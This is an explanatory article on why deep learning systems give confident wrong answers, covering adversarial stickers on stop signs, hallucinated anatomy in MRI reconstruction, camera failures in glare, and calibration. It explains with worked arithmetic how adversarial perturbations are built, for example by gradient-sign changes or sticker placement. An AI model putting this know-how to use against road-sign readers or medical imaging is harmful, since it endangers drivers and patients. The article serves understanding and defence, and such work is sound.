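# Confident wrong outputs in deep learning systems: altered road signs, hallucinated structures in medical images, and sensor errors

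## How these systems turn a sensor reading into an answer

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer adjusts the numbers in a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until the function reproduces a set of examples. Carmakers use these networks to read road signs and to steer, and makers of medical scanners use them to turn raw signals into pictures of the body. Occasionally a network produces a confident wrong output, which is a wrong answer that gives no reason for doubt because it has a high confidence score or, if it is a picture, looks as natural as a correct one.

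Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). At a hospital in Bern, a commercial network that shortens MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) scans added cartilage damage to the image of an intact hip joint (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, 2024). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes crashes in conditions such as glare, where Tesla's driver-assistance system either did not detect that its cameras were failing or alerted the driver only just before impact.

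These cases have different causes, but the systems involved all follow the same sequence of steps. Tracing that sequence from the start is the easiest way to see what went wrong in each case.

### From object to decision

A sensor picks up light, radio waves or X-rays coming from an object, such as a road sign, a hip joint or the lorry ahead. It records them as numbers, which are called the measurement. A network computes an output from the measurement, either a set of scores or an image. Software or a person then acts on the output.

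To read a road sign, a car uses a camera behind the windscreen to record daylight reflected off the sign as a grid of pixel values. A network then finds the sign in the image and gives each possible sign type a score. The car shows the matching symbol to the driver or, if it has more automation, changes speed by itself.

Automated driving adds steps after that. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides the software into perception (what is around the car), localization (where the car is), planning (which path to take) and control (the commands to steering, throttle and brakes). Some designs replace all of this with an end-to-end model, a single network that maps sensor input straight to control commands. Tesla's system, sold as Full Self-Driving, uses only cameras to view the road, and its software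 projects a path from what they record. A driver is still supposed to step in when the software cannot handle a situation.

A medical scanner needs a step that a camera does not. An MRI machine records radio signals from the body; a CT scanner (computed tomography) records how much X-ray radiation gets through it from many angles. Neither set of numbers looks like anatomy, so a computer has to work out a picture from them, and this computation is reconstruction. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) gives the usual way of writing it:

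$$y = A(x^*) + n$$

Here $x^*$ is the true object, $A$ is the forward model (the mathematical description of how the scanner turns an object into measurements), $n$ is noise, and $y$ is the resulting measurement. Reconstruction software uses $y$ and $A$ to estimate $x^*$. This gets harder when the hospital takes fewer measurements to shorten the scan, or lowers the X-ray dose to reduce the patient's exposure, because many different objects would then fit $y$ about equally well.

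### What the network computes

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression*, from Dive into Deep Learning, explains how a very small network computes scores for an image of four pixels and three possible answers: cat, chicken and dog. To score "cat", the network multiplies each pixel value by a number called a weight, then adds the four products and another number called the bias. It does the same for "chicken" and "dog" with other weights and biases, using twelve weights and three biases in total. For clothing photos of 28 by 28 pixels and ten categories, the same design needs 7,840 weights and ten biases. A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, because a single layer can separate its categories only by flat boundaries.

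The raw scores can be any numbers, negative ones included. To turn them into probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function. With $q$ categories and raw scores $o_1, \dots, o_q$, the probability for category $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{e^{o_1} + e^{o_2} + \dots + e^{o_q}}$$

Suppose the scores are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The network's answer is "chicken", and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that answer, 69%.

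Two properties of the formula matter for the errors described later. First, confidence depends only on the gaps between the highest score and the other two, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Second, the probabilities always sum to 1, so a classifier given a photo of a bicycle will still divide 100% among cat, chicken and dog, the only answers its designers gave it. Finding out whether answers given at 69% confidence are right 69% of the time, a property called calibration, requires a test on fresh examples.

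Training sets the values of the weights. The computer runs the network on an image with a known label and calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the true label a low probability. The loss here is the negative logarithm of that probability: 0.37 if the image was a chicken, 2.30 if it was a dog. The computer then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the label is "chicken", the change raises the chicken score and lowers each of the other two in proportion to the probability the network gave it. After many examples, the network usually gets the training images right, and with enough data it may also get new images of the same sort right.

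The condition "of the same sort" matters because training checks the network's outputs only on the training examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a network receives in use and the data it was trained on. The difference can be as ordinary as the patients' ages. Bosbach and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether a reconstruction tool trained on scans of adults works equally well on children. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that even a large medical dataset may contain no examples of a rare abnormality.

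The cat-chicken-dog network is a classifier, which takes one image and returns one category. A car must also locate the sign within a picture of the whole street. An object detector does this by returning a box, a category and a score for each object it finds. According to Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, sign-reading systems increasingly use object detectors. One-stage detectors, such as YOLO, predict boxes and categories in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions worth examining and then classify each one, which is slower but has a reputation for better accuracy. Software normally discards boxes whose score falls below a threshold. Unlike a classifier, a detector can therefore miss a sign altogether or report one where there is only a wall.

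A reconstruction network outputs a whole image rather than choosing from a list of categories. It is typically trained to match a good image of the same body from a full scan. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) notes that conventional reconstruction software follows mathematical rules with known guarantees, including bounds on the error. A network learns its rule partly or wholly from training data. Some networks start from the scanner's raw measurements, as the one in Bern did, and others clean up a finished image. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "restoration" for both. The image usually comes without a confidence score, so a radiologist has to judge it by how it looks. For a scan, "confident" can therefore only mean that the wrong image looks as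 plausible as a right one.

### Where each cause enters the chain

Stickers on a stop sign enter the chain at the first link. The camera works, and its measurement accurately records the sign with the stickers on it. But someone computed the stickers' shape and position to make a network err. A change to an input chosen for that purpose is called an adversarial perturbation. It is a physical perturbation if it is made on the real object rather than in the digital image.

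Glare corrupts the camera's measurement without changing the object. Low sun and fog act on the light between the sign and the camera, so neither the sign nor the camera is at fault. They still belong with sensor errors because they leave too little information about the scene in the camera's output. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, limits its definition of reduced visibility to conditions the vehicle cannot clear for itself. General rain may not qualify, because the car has wipers, and darkness may not, because it has headlights.

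When a network hallucinates a structure in a medical image, the scanned object is unaltered and the scanner may be working as its operators intended. The scanner collects limited data by design, and the network fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. This can add a false detail or smooth away a real one. Scanners have always produced artifacts, which are image features that come from the imaging process rather than the patient. Kc and colleagues observe that medical professionals can often recognise the older kinds, such as streaks. A hallucinated loop of bowel is much harder to recognise without a better scan for comparison.

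Real cases do not always fit neatly into this division. Mud on a stop sign, for example, changes the object, as a sticker does, and the camera records it faithfully. But it is not an adversarial perturbation, because nobody chose where it landed. If the same mud is on the lens, the fault is in the sensor, although the pixels that reach the network could be nearly identical. Eykholt and colleagues list debris "on the camera or on the road sign" among the everyday conditions in which their stickers had to work. They also made the stickers look like graffiti so that people would ignore them, which means a passer-by cannot tell the attack from vandalism.

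The division confuses where a fault enters the chain with whether someone caused it deliberately. Mud on a sign enters at the same point as a sticker, but it is accidental, like glare. Intent affects how often to expect wrong answers, because an attacker searches for a pattern that changes the system's answer, while a splash of mud forms one only by chance.

Errors are harder to classify when a network cleans up a noisy scan. A CT scan taken at a low X-ray dose is grainy, and a network can smooth the grain away. If the network turns a cluster of grain into something that looks like a lesion, the poor measurement suggests a sensor error, but radiologists are used to grain, and the network made it look like anatomy. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling* defines content as hallucinated if the reconstruction introduces or substantially amplifies it, if it looks like meaningful structure rather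 than random noise, and if it is unfaithful to the true object in a way that the measurement does not justify. By this definition, the false lesion is a hallucination, leftover grain is a measurement error, and plain blurring is neither. Deciding how much amplification is "substantial" still requires judgement. The definition also applies awkwardly to a real lesion that the network removes along with the grain, because it refers to content that is in the image. Kc and colleagues avoid this problem by explicitly counting the removal of true structures as hallucination.

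A single case can fall under all three headings. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction* describes an algorithm that searches for perturbations that cause hallucinations in the reconstructed image. The change is deliberate, it corrupts the network's input, and it leads the network to produce false anatomy.

The division is still useful for choosing remedies. Cleaning a lens does nothing about a sticker on a sign, and a longer scan leaves a reconstruction network less to fill in. Distribution shift can make any of these faults worse, so it does not need its own category. A network trained on few images of low sun or injured hips has less relevant data to rely on when the measurement is poor.

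### Errors of the model and errors of the system

An error by the network alone is a model-level failure. If the error reaches the product's display, actions or user, it is a system-level failure. For vehicles, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define a system-level failure as behaviour that deviates from the system's functional or safety requirements.

Many model errors do not affect the rest of the system. A camera takes many pictures of a sign as the car approaches, and tracking software links them, so one bad frame may not affect the result. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on attacks against the AI in automated vehicles, attributes this tolerance to the complexity of the whole system and to the feedback loop in which the car's movement changes what its sensors record next.

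The surrounding software can also prolong an error. Wang and colleagues describe a memory, common in commercial sign readers, that stores a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it. The system therefore keeps an early correct reading even if the detector later misses the sign, but it would also keep displaying a phantom sign that was detected only once. An end-to-end model has fewer points between camera and steering where other software could catch or preserve a misreading.

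In a hospital, the person who reads the scan is the main safeguard against the network's errors, and a plausible false lesion is the kind of error that person is least able to catch.

The stop sign in Eykholt and colleagues' work was a model-level failure because they built the classifiers themselves and no car acted on the output. The hip scan in Bern was a system-level failure because a commercial product displayed the false damage to its users, even though a conventional scan of the same joint was available and contradicted it. In the crashes that NHTSA describes, the error affected how the car drove, and the warning that should have prompted the driver to take over came too late or not at all.

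## Why a wrong answer can carry high confidence

A network's confidence score often stays high when the network is wrong, partly because of how networks learn and partly because of how they compute scores for unfamiliar inputs. Software that relies on low scores, the obvious sign of a possible error, may therefore fail to warn a driver in time.

### Calibration, accuracy and robustness

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it exactly. Call the network's answer $\hat{Y}$, its confidence in that answer $\hat{P}$, and the correct answer $Y$. Calibration is perfect if

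$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

A network is perfectly calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. Out of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct, though no real network meets this standard exactly.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. A network that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is well calibrated, unlike one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 99.9%. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a program can be perfectly calibrated if it ignores its input and always reports how common each category is. If 30% of the signs in a town are stop signs, such a program would report a 30% chance of a stop sign for every photo, which is correct on average but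 doesn't help tell one sign from another.

Robustness is a separate property: whether the answer stays correct when the input changes, for example when someone puts stickers on a road sign. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary signs may still be confidently wrong about signs with stickers.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Testers run the network on $n$ labelled images and sort its answers into $M$ bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compare the accuracy with the average confidence, then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

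$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 0% = 7.5%.

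ECE ignores the direction of the error. If the answers given at 95% had carried 65% confidence, the ECE would still be 0.075, though an underconfident network is usually safer for a car. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that changing the number of bins could reverse whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

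For safety, the biggest problem with ECE is that it averages over all the test images. If a network classifies 1,000 road signs, each at 90% confidence, and gets 900 right, its ECE is zero. But 950 of those signs might be clean, with 895 classified correctly, and the other 50 half covered in snow, with only 5 classified correctly. The network would then be right about 10% of the snowy signs while reporting 90% confidence, and the ECE would still be zero.

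Real tests show milder versions of this. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a vision-language classifier, which matches a picture to written category names, on ten image collections without further training. The classifier's ECE averaged 4.43% and ranged from 1.60% to 9.12% across the collections.

### Why training pushes confidence up

Guo and colleagues explain that even when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, its training loss is still above zero. Training can keep lowering the loss by raising the network's confidence.

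In the cat-chicken-dog classifier from the previous section, scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 gave "chicken" a probability of 69% and a loss of 0.37. Tripling every weight and bias changes the scores to 3.0, 6.6 and 0.9. The answer is still "chicken", but the confidence is now 97% and the loss is 0.03. If the picture shows a chicken, training favors the change because it lowers the loss. If it shows a dog, the loss rises from about 2.3 to 5.7. By this stage the network already gets the training images right, so very few of them incur this larger loss, but many new images do.

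Overconfidence arises when a large network fits a limited set of examples too closely. The loss function is not really the cause, since, as Minderer and colleagues note, with unlimited data it would be lowest when the probabilities were correct.

Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on the same images rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse. The network finished with an ECE of 12.7%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s that made more mistakes. In further experiments, ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, and when they reduced weight decay, a penalty on large weights. That fits the explanation, since larger weights produce larger scores, but they don't claim that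 these changes cause the miscalibration.

### Confidence far from the training data

Overfitting accounts for excess confidence on ordinary images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give a different argument for why confidence can be high on inputs unlike anything in the training set. The argument applies to networks whose non-linear step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a very common function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

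As long as no ReLU in the network switches between outputting zero and passing its input through unchanged, each category's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weighted sums. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a larger and larger number moves the image outward through this space along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and come back to it, and the number of regions is finite, so the image must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, every score changes at a constant rate. Unless two categories tie for the fastest rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit.

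Take two categories and a margin that grows by 0.1 for each unit of distance $d$. Softmax then gives the leading category a confidence of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1d}}$$

At distance 10 the confidence is 73%. At distance 50 the margin is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, and at distance 100 it is 99.995%. The input gets stranger as the distance grows, but nothing has made the answer more likely to be right.

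The theorem assumes that no two categories have identical weights within a region, which is almost always true of an ordinary trained network. A more serious limitation is that pixel values cannot grow forever, because brightness stops at white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, so their measurements on images matter more here than the proof. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles. The network's average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photos of house numbers and 82.5% on blurred random noise, although none of the ten categories could be right for either of the last two.

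They then retrained the network to spread its probabilities evenly over noise images, including noise that a search algorithm had adjusted to raise the network's confidence. Accuracy on the original task did not drop. Confidence fell to 10% on plain noise, the lowest possible value with ten categories, and to 26% on photos of house numbers. On CIFAR-100 photos, which show other everyday objects, it stayed at 76%. The retraining lowered confidence on images that look nothing like the training photos but barely changed it for unfamiliar objects in ordinary-looking photos, which a car is more likely to encounter.

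The growth in confidence is avoidable in principle. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category to the network and proves that, far from the training data, this category scores higher than the original ones.

A stickered stop sign still looks much like the signs in the training set, so distance from the training data does not explain the error. Hein and colleagues also tested adversarial perturbations of their own test images, and the average confidence of their normally trained networks was 99.9% or higher. A network can therefore be extremely confident about a wrong answer quite close to familiar data, more because someone searched for the error than because the input is unfamiliar.

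### How the evidence changed between 2014 and 2021

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an early search of this kind in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their program made random changes to a picture and kept the new version whenever a network gave it a higher score for some category than any earlier picture had received. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced meaningless patterns that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection, was harder to fool. Pictures that began as random pixels reached a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 rounds. Pictures from a program that draws regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as real photos.

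Some of these patterns partly make sense once one knows the label. The "baseball", for instance, has red stitching on a white background. The network had learned features that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 categories, and those features were enough to produce the label without a ball in the image. The experiment proved that such images exist, but it provides little evidence of how often a camera would encounter one. AlexNet is also a weak model by present standards, with an error rate of 42.6% on ordinary test photos.

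Ovadia and colleagues studied image distortions more like those from a dirty lens. They applied 16 kinds, such as blur, at five strengths each, without searching for the worst case. For a standard 50-layer network on ImageNet, the median expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.102 over the distorted sets, and a quarter of the sets had an ECE of at least 0.164. A smaller network on CIFAR-10 did worse, with a median of 0.127 and a quarter of the sets at 0.288 or more. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion got stronger, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty.

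Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that some of the newest were both accurate and well calibrated, which contradicted the view, reasonable in 2019, that better networks were more overconfident. Notable examples were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do without the small sliding filters (convolutions) of earlier networks. Bad images still made calibration worse, but it declined more slowly in these models. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on distorted ones. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture explained the newer models' better calibration. The amount of training data did not seem to be the reason, because a 300-fold increase in the images used for initial training left calibration almost unchanged in one family of networks.

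They also asked which model a user should choose if one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. In their simulation, the system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty, and the more accurate model had the lower total penalty in every practical case they tried.

### Where current models stand

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones and found that the newer ones' confidence was lower than their accuracy on clean ImageNet photos. The newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photos collected in the same way, the newer models' ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while the older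 models' ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051.

A distribution shift raises confidence relative to accuracy in all six models. The newer models start out underconfident, so the shift happens to cancel part of that bias and their calibration error falls. Starting out underconfident is still safer than starting out overconfident, but the falling error doesn't mean that the newer networks can detect bad images.

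The advantage also disappeared in medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on medical images and then tested them on corrupted photos of skin lesions. Calibration error rose with classification error in all four, including the two newer designs. They conclude that the steady calibration on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar photos rather than from the architecture, which seems to conflict with what Minderer and colleagues suspected.

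Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on realistic shifts, such as a hospital's change of scanner. Classifiers built on foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data, were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Model size did not explain the difference. Perhaps broad prior training helps a lot, but more of it helps much less.

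The 2026 calibration figures are good for everyday photos and much more uneven elsewhere. *M-PFT* (2026) tested a vision-language classifier on four altered versions of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions, and found an average ECE of 3.92% without further training and 2.03% with the paper's own tuning method. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image models. Corrupting retinal photos raised the ECE of one model, LLaVA-Med, by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On skin images, two other models still separated the categories well while their ECE rose by about 0.1. On chest X-rays, ECE rose by at most 0.038. Across all the combinations tested, the loss of calibration correlated only moderately (0.63) with the loss of discriminating power, so a hospital that monitored only how well a model separates sick from healthy could miss a loss of calibration.

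Confidence is harder to assess in chat assistants that accept images, because users normally see text and no probability. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, but that is a different quantity from a softmax score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored these stated confidences with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. These results cover question answering in general and don't show how stated confidence behaves when the photo is blurred.

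The old rule that deep networks are overconfident no longer holds for strong classifiers on clean everyday photos. It is still a sensible assumption for specialised systems with degraded inputs, such as a car's vision system in fog or a hospital's imaging model used with a new scanner.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

The simplest repair leaves the network alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

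$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j/T}}{e^{o_1/T} + \dots + e^{o_q/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the chicken classifier's scores become 0.5, 1.1 and 0.15, and its confidence drops from 69% to 52%. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence instead. Neither changes the order of the scores, so a wrong answer stays wrong. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training.

The method works well even though it adjusts only a single number. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 12.67% to 0.96% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, and from 6.28% to 1.99% for a 161-layer network on ImageNet.

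But $T$ corrects only for the overconfidence measured on the images used to choose it. Suppose a sign reader averages 95% confidence and 80% accuracy in daylight, and engineers choose a $T$ that lowers the average confidence to 80%. If accuracy then drops to 50% in fog, the raw scores may barely change, which would leave the adjusted confidence near 80%, about 30 points too high. Engineers would need labelled foggy images to find the right $T$ for fog, and a different kind of fog might need another value.

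Ovadia and colleagues observed roughly this. On their distorted ImageNet sets, temperature scaling lowered the median expected calibration error (ECE) only from 0.102 to 0.072, and it helped less as the distortions grew. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, performed better.

Temperature scaling can make newer models' calibration worse on corrupted images. These models start out underconfident, so the adjustment raises their confidence, even though lower confidence would have been more appropriate for those images. Among newer models, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on clean photos from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised EVA's by 0.034 at the strongest level of corruption. For satellite images at the strongest corruption, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.058 for one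 model and lowered it by 0.025 for another.

Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration images, to the set used for the fit. This improved single networks' calibration on shifted data but often worsened it on familiar data. Most likely, the texture pictures just lower the fitted confidence on all images.

Good calibration on familiar data may not carry over to new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a video-language model's internal activity to judge whether the model has seen enough to answer. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with its original cut-off and 87% of the time with one chosen for the new data. Its scores still contained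 useful information, but a given score no longer meant the same thing, and correcting the scores required labels from the new setting.

No temperature prevents high confidence on inputs far from the training data either. Dividing a margin of $0.1d$ by $T = 2$ gives $0.05d$, which still grows without limit as the distance $d$ increases, so the network reaches 99.3% confidence at distance 100 instead of 50.

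### Images that come without a score

A road-sign classifier's confidence may be misleading, but testers can compare it with how often the classifier is right. A reconstruction network usually outputs only an image, with no confidence score. Without a score, testers can't sort its results into confidence bins to calculate an expected calibration error (ECE), and temperature scaling has nothing to correct.

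That leaves the radiologist to judge from the image's appearance how far to trust it. This worked fairly well with older reconstruction methods, because too little data tended to make an image visibly poor, which was a reason to be careful. A network that has learned to match images from full scans tends to produce something that looks like a full scan even when the measurement is poor. The sharpness then comes largely from the training examples and is a bad guide to how much the scanner measured.

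## How a sticker changes what a network reads

A network can read a stop sign with a few stickers on it as a speed limit sign, even though a driver would still see a stop sign. The reason is easiest to see in changes much smaller than a sticker, which researchers studied first.

### What makes a change adversarial

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual formal definition of an adversarial perturbation. If a classifier $f$ labels an image $x$ correctly, a change $\delta$ is adversarial when

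$$f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

and a person would still give the image its original label. The size $\|\delta\|$ is often the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is a limit that the researchers set. In a targeted attack the wrong label has to be a particular one, such as "speed limit 45". In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do.

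Random noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation, but it isn't chosen for its effect on the network and usually has little effect. Vandalism is deliberate but rarely aimed at a network. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) mentions putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it over, either of which hides the sign from people too. Graffiti can still fool a network by accident. *ShapeShifter* (2018) shows ordinary photos in which an object detector mistook stop signs for something else. The signs had graffiti or stickers on them, or were in another language.

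Natural look-alikes, such as a shirt with a stop sign printed on it, cause a different kind of mistake. The network correctly recognises the picture of a stop sign but wrongly treats it as an instruction to traffic.

Stickers don't fit the formal definition well because anyone can see them. The change can count as small only if you measure it by the number of altered pixels, and even then it is fairly large.

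### Why many tiny changes add up

The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a network misclassify images by searching for changes that people could hardly see. The same change could also fool a second network they had trained on different images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then showed that simple arithmetic is enough to produce such changes.

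Take a classifier with a single layer, two categories ("stop" and "speed limit") and an image of 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The margin, which is the score for "speed limit" minus the score for "stop", is then a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each pixel then pushes the margin the same way, and the total shift is

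$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5$$

If the margin is −1 before the attack, the classifier gives "speed limit" a probability of 27% and labels the sign "stop". After the attack, the margin is 4 and the classifier labels the sign "speed limit" with 98% confidence, although no pixel has changed by more than 5% of the range from black to white.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because about half the pixels push the margin up and half push it down. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift is 0.05, which would move the 27% to about 28%. The gap widens in larger images, because the attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the shift from noise grows only with the square root of that number.

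A sticker makes a big change to a few pixels instead of a tiny change to all of them, but the same calculation applies. If an attacker can switch 500 of the 10,000 pixels between black and white, each in the direction that raises the margin, the margin rises by 500 × 0.01 × 1, which is again 5.

In a deep network, a pixel's effect depends on the rest of the image, so no fixed list of weights can describe it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead used the gradient, which shows how the loss changes when each pixel is made slightly brighter. They moved every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raised the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Each pixel changed by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable.

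Networks trained on digits with random noise as large as the adversarial changes still got between 86% and 90% of the adversarial digits wrong, so training with noise gave almost no protection.

### Competing explanations

The arithmetic is exact for one layer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it also explains the errors of deep networks, because designers make these networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

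Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are nearly linear between an image and its adversarial version. A ReLU network follows one linear rule in each region of its input space, so they counted the regions crossed by the straight line between the two images. If the network were linear there, the line would stay in one region. It crossed many, and usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along the line, the slope of the network's output differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were also more linear than ordinary ones, although the near-linearity explanation implies they should be less linear. Small changes can still add up to a large effect, but near-linearity looks like a poor account of why deep networks are so easy to attack.

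Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training data. They call any function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number a feature; one might measure how furry the pictured object is. With two categories labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y \cdot \phi(x)\,\bigr] \ge \rho > 0$$

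It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\, y \cdot \phi(x + \delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile feature helps a network predict the correct label, but small changes to the image can disrupt it. It might be a faint texture that occurs more often in photos of cats than of dogs. Training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it. An attacker can then change the texture without visibly changing the cat.

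To test this, they slightly altered each training photo in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network put it in a different, randomly chosen category, and then relabelled the photo with that wrong category. To a person, the photos just looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. A new network trained only on these photos got 63.3% of normal test photos right, compared with 10% for random guessing. In a harder version, they gave every photo in a category the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would learn the wrong answers. The network still got 43.7% right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

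*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises the objection that the fresh network may just be copying the one that produced the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the result holds even when the two networks have different architectures, so what transfers must be features, as they originally claimed, and not weights. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also supports their claim. It averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for the same image, which cancelled out much of the apparent noise and revealed recognisable shapes, including parts of a frog.

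This account is incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one network but not others trained the same way. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on images with such perturbations, accuracy was no better than guessing, at 11.3% in the random version and 7.8% in the fixed version. These perturbations contain nothing useful about the categories and instead exploit a quirk of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist.

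Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common each kind is. They attacked one network and checked whether the same perturbations affected four others that differed only in their random starting weights. When the attack could change each pixel by only 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of the successful perturbations barely affected the other four. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. This suggests that very small attacks often rely on quirks of one network, while larger ones almost always rely on features that the networks share.

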